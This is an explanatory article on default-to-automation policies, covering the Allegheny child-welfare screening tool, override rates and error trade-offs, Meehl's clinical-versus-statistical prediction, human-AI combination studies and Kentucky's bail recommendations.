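# Default-to-automation policies: when algorithmic decisions should be the starting point and when humans should override them

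## What it means to make an algorithm's decision the default

A default-to-automation policy lets an algorithm's output take effect unless a person acts to change it. Public agencies, lenders, insurers and online platforms adopt such policies, or similar ones, because they decide more cases than their staff could study one by one. The policies differ in who may change the outcome and how hard it is to do so.

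The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, makes investigation the default for some reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Hotline staff make more than 80 decisions a day on whether to send an investigator. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records that public bodies already hold. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software sets the decision to "investigate", and the investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor changes that setting.

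The investigation is the default decision, the outcome that takes effect unless a person acts to change it. A supervisor who changes it is making an override, a decision by an authorised person that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. When the score is 12 or lower and every child in the household is at least seven, the same software instead defaults to "do not investigate", and a supervisor must override this for the family to get a visit.

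### Predictions and recommendations

The hotline software predicts how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. It then recommends "investigate" or "do not investigate" based on a threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes. Allegheny County set its threshold for investigation at 18, but it could have picked 17 or 19 without changing any of the predictions.

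People often use the word "algorithm" for both a prediction and the action attached to it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the two by placing decision systems on a spectrum. At one end, officials decide without an algorithm. Next, they see only a prediction, and then a prediction with a recommended action. At the other end, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome and nobody has discretion. The default at the Allegheny hotline falls between a recommendation and a binding rule, since the recommended action takes effect automatically unless a supervisor stops it.

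Albright estimates that lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30 to 40 percent when Kentucky added recommendations to the risk predictions its bail judges could already see.

### Four arrangements

When a score is shown as advice, nothing happens until an official decides, but the score can still become the default without anyone having chosen that. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced such a tool in 2017. It graded suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending and left the choice between custody and rehabilitation to officers. In practice, officers frequently followed the grade, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Where staff rely this heavily on a score, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as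 if it were deciding alone.

When an algorithm's decision is a default that staff can override, the recommended action goes ahead unless an authorised employee changes it, usually before the affected person hears anything. Overriding takes more effort than agreeing, and how much more depends on the workplace. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that put job seekers into one of three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In those offices, the default was close to a binding rule even though the regulations allowed overrides.

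**Some automatic decisions stand unless the affected person appeals.** No employee looks at the case first. When a platform's software suspends an account, or an agency sends debt notices straight from a data match, the person who receives the decision has to get any mistake corrected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that decision-makers can act on an algorithm's output, while the people subject to it can only respond, appeal or contest. An appeal is the affected person's request to have a decision reconsidered. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the organisation then changes, so it leaves out people who never appealed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating few objections as a sign of success, because people may not know the procedure or may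 fear that using it will harm them.

In a sorting arrangement, the system settles the clear cases automatically and passes the rest to people. In a benefits office, for instance, the software might approve ordinary applications and leave a caseworker to decide any file in which the income records conflict with what the applicant declared. No caseworker sees the other files, so an applicant who disputes one of those decisions has to appeal. The arrangement therefore depends on how well the system separates clear cases from unclear ones, because a mistake made with high confidence is not sent to a caseworker. The EDPS cautions that a system may also proceed despite registering high uncertainty, unless its designers built in an explicit step that hands the case to a person.

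Organisations that use any of these arrangements tend to promise human review, but this can involve very little. In the stricter sense, human review means that a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case. The EDPS borrows a similar test from Sterz and colleagues (2024), who add that the reviewer must be trying to reduce the risk of harm, which is hard to expect from someone whose targets reward speed. An outsider can check some of this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions about whether the job description mentions the power to override and whether the number of cases per shift is capped.

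It is hard to decide what information to give people alongside a recommendation, because an explanation can make a bad recommendation easier to accept. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect machine recommendations that came with simple, readable explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

### Two kinds of error

An algorithm that recommends investigations can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting on a case that did not warrant it, such as investigating a family whose children are safe. A false negative is failing to act on a case that did, such as sending nobody to a child in danger. The illustrative counts below are for one algorithm with one threshold, applied to 1,000 reports from each of two groups of families.

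| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, child in danger | 240 | 60 |
| Flagged, child safe (false positive) | 160 | 40 |
| Not flagged, child in danger (false negative) | 60 | 90 |
| Not flagged, child safe | 540 | 810 |
| Share of flagged reports with a child in danger | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| False positive rate, among safe children | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
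| False negative rate, among children in danger | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

In both groups, 60 percent of flagged reports and 10 percent of unflagged reports concern a child in danger. Yet a safe family in group A is almost five times as likely to be investigated as one in group B, and the algorithm misses endangered children three times as often in group B. This happens because danger is twice as common among the reports from group A (300 in 1,000, against 150 in group B), so more of those reports score above the threshold, including more about safe families. Nobody programmed the algorithm to treat the groups differently.

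In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, a model generally cannot make its flags equally reliable for both groups and also give both the same error rates. An agency could equalise the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but a flag would then mean a different level of risk depending on the family's group, which many people would also call unfair.

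Overall accuracy can hide serious errors. The algorithm in the table correctly classifies 78 percent of the reports from group A and 87 percent of those from group B, yet it misses most of the endangered children in group B. An algorithm that never flagged anyone in group B would still be right about 85 percent of that group's reports. Lowering the threshold would find more of the missed children but also send investigators to more safe families. How many needless visits are worth one child found is a question of values, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about the choice of threshold in court.

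No real agency could complete this table from its own files, because it sees results only for some decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that a child-welfare agency observes some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports it investigated. Courts have the same gap, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the problem to the data, which come from the same decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve.

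Released defendants may be a poor guide to how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed the second group for a reason the records do not contain. Overrides have the same problem, because when a supervisor cancels an investigation, no one collects the evidence that would have shown whether cancelling it was right.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

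Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and the EDPS notes that this happened to experienced readers and beginners.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than a human's. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, summarises the early experiments, in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake gave its forecasts less weight afterwards, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. Other experiments found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a human, so whether people underweight or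 favour algorithmic advice depends on the setting.

Outside the laboratory, aversion to algorithms is hard to tell from good judgment. Liu and colleagues mention a large randomised pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested an employment programme for each job seeker. Whether this was aversion or good judgment depends on whether the tool's suggestions were better than their own.

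### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that hotline staff agreed with 61 percent of the "investigate" defaults between December 2016 and November 2018, an override rate of 39 percent. Nobody can tell from that rate alone whether the overrides spared families a pointless visit or left children in danger.

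Suppose supervisors override 100 of the 400 flagged reports in Group A of the table, a rate of 25 percent. That rate could mean that they prevented 100 needless investigations of safe families, or that they withdrew help from 100 children in danger who were about to get it.

A low override rate can result from an accurate algorithm, but also from tired reviewers or a manager who forbids overrides. A high rate is just as ambiguous. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly to be faulty in design and says it should not be in use. Frequent overrides are a sensible warning sign, but they can mislead. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that experts look harder at high-stakes cases, so overrides may be more common there even when the outputs are no worse than elsewhere. In a field trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges who saw a risk tool's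 recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, yet their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

Which recommendations people override matters more. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. Allegheny's staff did better when a fault displayed wrong scores during the tool's first year. Their decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown.

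Finding out which overrides were right takes an audit, in which someone other than the person who decided checks a sample of decisions or the whole system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes that auditors read individual cases alongside the rates and examine the reasons staff gave and the time they spent. The EDPS suggests recording every override, sampling a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10 percent, and planting artificial errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as long as this affects no real person. Its checklist also calls for samples with both positive and negative outcomes. At a hotline, that means rereading reports that nobody investigated, because a sample of investigations alone would contain no false negatives.

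## The argument for starting from the algorithm, and the arithmetic of overrides

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, which is the oldest reason for letting an algorithm's output stand. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made whether they do a central question of applied psychology with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining the same facts about a person, such as test results, life history and interview ratings. In the clinical method an expert weighs the facts informally, perhaps after a case conference, while in the mechanical method an equation combines them.

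Meehl had only about 20 comparisons in 1954. By 1996 there were 136, and Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reported that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the research in 2000 and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface to his book, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of studies favoured the clinician.

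In about half of these studies, neither the expert nor the formula was clearly more accurate. When accuracy is equal, the cheaper and faster method is the better choice, which matters to an institution with a heavy caseload. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and argue that experts would sometimes do better to hand their whole caseload to a simple formula and accept the result. The studies support starting from the formula, but they compared an expert alone with a formula alone, so they don't show whether an expert who can correct the formula would do better still.

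Another reason to start from the algorithm is consistency. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a parody that treats human judgment as a risky new technology, gives two examples. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71 percent. When pathologists graded the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their grades was 0.63, where perfect agreement would give 1. In a noisy office, an applicant's outcome depends partly on who happens to open the file. A fixed algorithm gives the same output for the same inputs, although that output may be wrong every time.

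Starting from the algorithm also saves staff time. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes for a file, 10,000 files take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. Reading only the 800 most doubtful files takes 200 hours.

An agency can also correct an algorithm centrally. If an auditor finds that the software misreads seasonal income, a programmer can change the rule once and every later decision will follow it. If 100 caseworkers misread seasonal income, the agency has to retrain all of them and check that the training worked. The agency gets this advantage only if somebody looks for the errors.

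### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the classic reason for allowing overrides. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening. A friend knows that the man has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't account for, and can confidently predict that he will stay at home.

The friend is right to overrule the formula because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. According to the biographical article *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information this clear, and so are rarely justified in overruling a valid formula.

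The usual warning is that people think they see "broken legs", decisive facts that the algorithm lacks, more often than they really do. A letter showing that an applicant lost her job yesterday comes close to one, because the database has not yet been updated. A caseworker's feeling that an applicant is unreliable does not, because the caseworker cannot verify it and probably does not know how often such feelings are right. Caseworkers can also count a fact twice, by overriding because of a missed payment that the algorithm has already used.

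### How many overrides have to be right

Simple arithmetic shows how good overrides have to be. Suppose an agency makes N two-way decisions, such as grant or deny, and the algorithm gets a share *a* of them right. Staff override *k* decisions, and *c* of those overrides correct an error. The remaining *k − c* overrides must turn a right decision into a wrong one, because there are only two possible answers. The number of right decisions is then:

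aN + c − (k − c) = aN + 2c − k

This is higher than the original *aN* only if *c* is more than half of *k*. So if both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them correct an error. The table applies this to 10,000 decisions, of which the algorithm gets 90 percent right.

| Overrides | Overrides that correct an error | Right decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
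| None | 0 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 800, chosen at random | 80 | 8,360 | 83.6% |
| 800 | 300 | 8,800 | 88% |
| 800 | 400 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 800 | 500 | 9,200 | 92% |

The staff who correct 300 errors do nearly four times better than chance, since picking files at random would have found only 80, but their overrides still make the results worse. To break even, they need to pick files on which the algorithm is wrong five times as often as usual, or 25 times as often if the algorithm were 98 percent accurate.

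### When one error costs more than the other

Wrongful denials and wrongful grants count equally toward accuracy. Suppose all 800 overrides reverse denials, and the agency thinks denying an eligible person does five times as much harm as paying an ineligible one. If 300 of the overrides are right, they prevent that many wrongful denials, or 1,500 units of harm. The other 500 create wrongful grants, which do 500 units of harm. Accuracy still falls from 90 to 88 percent, but total harm falls by 1,000 units.

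The same costs give a rule for individual cases. If *p* is the chance that an applicant is eligible, denying her application has an expected cost of 5p and granting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. A caseworker should reverse the denial when 5p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when *p* is above 1/6. By this standard, the 800 reversals would reduce harm even if only 134 of them were right.

To turn a grant into a denial, however, the caseworker should be more than 5/6 sure that the applicant is ineligible. An agency that weighs the two errors this way could sensibly let any caseworker reverse a denial but require a second signature to reverse a grant.

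*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses the general form of this rule for judges and doctors. Under the rule, a judge should jail a defendant only if the chance of a bad outcome exceeds the harm of jailing someone needlessly, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly releasing someone.

If staff have good reason to reverse many denials, the agency may have set its threshold too high. An algorithm that denies everyone with less than an even chance of being eligible gives wrongful denials and wrongful grants equal weight. Lowering the threshold to 1/6 would grant many of those applications automatically, and staff could spend their time looking for facts the algorithm lacks.

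### The cost of review and Chow's rule

Staff do not know in advance which 800 denials to reverse. If they have to read 4,000 files to find them, they prevent 1,000 units of harm, or a quarter of a unit per file. The review is worth doing only if that benefit outweighs the effort of reading a file.

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, developed a rule in 1957 and 1970 for deciding which cases a machine should leave undecided. Let *p* be the algorithm's confidence in its best answer, *e* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of passing the case to a person. An automatic decision has an expected cost of (1 − p)e. Under Chow's rule, the system passes the case on when this exceeds *r*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − r/e. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $10, a person should see every case on which the algorithm is less than 90 percent confident.

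This simple version assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make the wrong decision in 5 percent of cases, each review costs $10 plus an expected $5 in errors, and the cut-off falls to 85 percent.

The rule gives two cut-offs when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the benefits office example, if a wrongful denial counts as a loss of five units, a wrongful grant as one, and a review as half a unit, the software should deny applicants with less than a 10 percent chance of being eligible, grant those with more than a 50 percent chance, and send everyone in between to a caseworker.

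Chow's rule works only if the algorithm's confidence is accurate, meaning that about 90 percent of the decisions it makes with 90 percent confidence are right. The rule helps less if reviewers find the same cases difficult, which is likely when missing documents make a file ambiguous.

### What experiments show about people and algorithms together

The arithmetic shows what overrides would have to achieve, and experiments show how often people achieve it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

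The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as in most default decisions, the gap was wider (g = −0.27). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

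The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. People identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the algorithm.

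This is a problem for default-to-automation policies because an agency has the strongest reason to start from an algorithm when it is more accurate than the staff, which is also when letting staff overrule it tends to make the results worse. Results vary widely around the averages, though, and some people do beat the algorithm, including some of the 62 judges in a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the pooled studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss.

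*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the losses. It analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of cases, the AI was right and disagreed with the person's first judgment, and people adopted its answer in only 34 percent of those cases. In another 13 percent, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80 percent of those cases. If keeping one's own answer counts as an override, these figures imply that about 43 percent of overrides were right, while more than half would have to be right to improve accuracy.

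Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. In their calculations, this beat showing people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, the procedure needs one person for every case and a second for 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, so it gives up much of the saving that leads agencies to automate. The researchers also only simulated it, by recombining existing judgments from people who hadn't worked this way.

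Newer AI systems have not removed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 54 experiments measured the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

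### Learning from feedback and repeated use

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when an algorithm is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with that feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

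Studies with feedback tended to report better results than those without, and the difference was clearest when the AI also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the estimate was uncertain enough to include no effect. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. In many agencies, staff could not get such feedback because the outcomes are missing.

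People may also change over months of using a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (18.6 percent) examined change over repeated use. They recommend measuring a habituation effect, which compares people who have had the tool all along with people seeing it for the first time. An agency would need this measure to know whether its reviewers are becoming less attentive. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. An agency would need that comparison to know whether its reviewers could still do the job if the system failed.

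### Why the right to adjust can lower accuracy

Letting people change an algorithm's output can make them more willing to use it. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and describe the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and they knew the two sources were equally accurate.

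When students could not adjust the algorithm's estimates, they chose to use them 66 percent of the time. When they could, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They adjusted the estimates with the largest errors less often and by smaller amounts. The students were making numerical guesses about strangers, so trained caseworkers with extra information might do better. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, uses such evidence to criticise laws that rely on human oversight.

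Employees may also have personal reasons not to override a bad recommendation. In their 2022 paper, McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a reference point and faces an extra penalty if she departs from it and is wrong. The penalty could be an audit or public criticism, or it could come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

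In the benefits example, a caseworker who weighs only the harm to applicants and the public should reverse a denial when the chance of eligibility is above 1/6. Suppose she also expects a reprimand, which she counts as four units of harm, if she grants benefits against the recommendation and is wrong. She now counts a wrongful grant as five units instead of one, the same as a wrongful denial, so she reverses a denial only when the chance of eligibility is above 1/2. She therefore upholds denials for applicants whose chance is between 1/6 and 1/2, even though granting them benefits would reduce expected harm to applicants and the public.

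McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers make a recommendation less often if staff are reluctant to reject it. They also suggest a "don't know" output for uncertain cases, so that staff can use their own information without going against a recommendation. This output resembles Chow's rule, but its purpose is to keep recommendations from swaying staff's judgment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, ran an online experiment in which participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with recommendations from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Those who used it did better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone. This is a single experiment with hypothetical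 decisions, but it shows that people can improve on an algorithm's decisions when designers choose recommendations for their effect on the final decision.

### Which decider people prefer

Fewer errors may not be enough to make people accept a decision. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* summarises a survey of about 4,000 people by law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch. Each respondent considered a decision about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey initially assigned the decision to a person or an algorithm, gave information such as cost, speed and accuracy, and let the respondent switch.

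Overall, 52.2 percent of participants chose the algorithm. Of those first given an algorithm, 62 percent kept it, while 58 percent of those first given a human did the same. When one decider made many errors and the other few, 74 percent chose the more accurate one. With no information about accuracy, 65 percent chose the human. Higher stakes also made people more likely to choose a human, and 56 percent wanted one to decide the traffic fine.

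The survey suggests that most people have no fixed objection to algorithms in everyday decisions. It is weaker evidence about how people feel when they have just lost an income or a home, because respondents chose before any decision was made and had nothing real to lose.

### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Some objections to algorithmic decisions would remain even if the algorithm made fewer errors than any person. One is that people facing a serious loss have a claim to be heard by someone who can understand them and answer for the decision. A hearing can improve accuracy by revealing a decisive fact missing from the records, but it also shows respect, which a lower error rate does not provide.

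Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that this justifies a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers arguments based on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on individual treatment, and on effects on others, and concludes that none of them supports such a right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A caseworker with 15 minutes and a paper file may not hear the applicant either.

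Huq's argument works better against a right to have a human decide first than against a right to have a human review the decision later. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong about a particular applicant, who then needs someone able to look at her evidence.

Another objection is that people need reasons they can contest, and a family told only that its report scored 18 has none. Defenders of algorithms reply that the reasons people give for their decisions can be unreliable too. Behavioral Scientist describes a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated. He pointed to a shovel because his right hemisphere had seen a snowy scene, but his left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had seen only a chicken claw. He said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

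But even an inaccurate reason can be useful to the person who receives it. An applicant told that she missed an appointment can prove that she attended. An agency could give people the same chance to contest an automated decision by disclosing the facts and the rule behind it, which is easier with a simple formula than with a complex model.

The last objection is that an algorithm repeats its mistakes. A hundred caseworkers make different errors, so an applicant refused by one might succeed with another. An algorithm that misreads seasonal income will refuse the same seasonal workers every time they apply. If the fault affects 2 percent of 10,000 decisions a month and takes six months to find, the agency will have made 1,200 wrong decisions.

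Once the agency finds the fault, it can search its records for everyone affected and reopen their cases, which would be much harder if 100 caseworkers had each made their own mistakes. Overrides can help it find the fault sooner. If staff in several offices keep overriding decisions in the same kind of case for the same reason, the agency should check the rule, because correcting it would also help the applicants whose files nobody reviewed.

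## Bail recommendations and the judges who depart from them

Bail courts provide some of the best evidence on whether officials improve an algorithm's results when they override it. Many US judges see a risk score and a recommendation before they decide, and court records show whether the people they release miss a hearing or are arrested again. Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so researchers can compare judges as if they had seen similar defendants.

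### How a risk score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins or drug treatment, require money bail, or order detention. A defendant who can't raise the money stays in jail, so a high bail often has the same effect as a detention order.

A judge sets bail before the court has decided whether the defendant is guilty, so bail is not a punishment. The judge is supposed to set the lightest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. That requires predicting pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. People awaiting trial make up about two-thirds of US jail inmates, according to figures that Albright cites, and detention affects the chance of a conviction.

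Most of the tools that make this prediction are simple. Kentucky's tool added up points for things like an earlier missed hearing or another pending case. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Among crime-risk tools in use, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

The tools predict misconduct better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In the studies of six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given one defendant who went on to commit misconduct and one who did not, a tool would give the first a higher score 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

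A court or legislature then attaches actions to the scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes one such system in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each defendant gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Defendants who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total, get a recommendation to detain, whatever their other score. The rest get a recommendation to release, with or without check-ins.

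### Simulating a court without judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made the best-known case that an algorithm could choose whom to release better than judges do. They trained a model on past cases and simulated a rule that jails the defendants with the highest predicted risk. In the working-paper version, they reported that the rule could cut the jail population by 42 percent with no increase in crime, while also reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

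Differences between judges let the researchers partly work around the missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. If defendants were assigned to judges at random, the two groups of 100 should be alike. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour is on record, and have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest for jail. If the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

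The strict judges in the data jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. The researchers also calculated a worst case, in which every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

However, the algorithm replaces the judge in the simulation, whereas courts have kept the judge and added the algorithm as advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that an algorithm can outperform judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions.

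### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a prediction

Kentucky's judges had access to risk predictions before they began to receive bail recommendations. In early 2011, a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, worked out the risk level and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

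In June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, introduced a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and officers went on calculating risk as before. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The recommendation was weaker than a default decision because nothing took effect until the judge decided.

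The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a threshold matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, while the law covered scores below 14. The legislature was therefore deciding how many people should go free without paying when it chose 14.

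Albright measured the effect in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. One of her methods compares low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law took effect, judges waived money bail for 31 percent of the low- and moderate-risk group. That rate then rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. This method assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed in the same way without the law. They had moved together before it, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data because the state had changed its scoring in March.

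Her other method uses only defendants close to the threshold. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below a score of 14 than at 14. The recommendation cannot explain all of this gap, because defendants at 14 also carried the label "high risk" and more of them had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges waived money bail for only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

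The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a prediction they had not heard before. Albright tested for this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the estimate to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives her range of 30 to 40 percent.

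The most persuasive check involves people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to know that these defendants were low risk. They already waived money bail for 66 percent of them, yet that rate still rose by about 15 percentage points.

### Who takes the blame

Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can prove that a person she jailed would have behaved well. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release weakens that reason because she can attribute the decision to the legislature.

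In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

*m* × (cost to her of a visible mistake) > *d* × (cost to her of jailing someone)

Here *m* is the chance of misconduct if she waives money bail, and *d* is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. Suppose *d* is one half, and she loses one unit when a defendant is jailed and five when she makes a visible mistake. She then sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. If the recommendation halves her loss from a mistake, her cut-off rises to 20 percent. She now releases everyone whose chance of misconduct is between 10 and 20 percent without money bail, although her predictions have not changed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of the penalty for departing from a recommendation, described in the previous section, works in much the same way.

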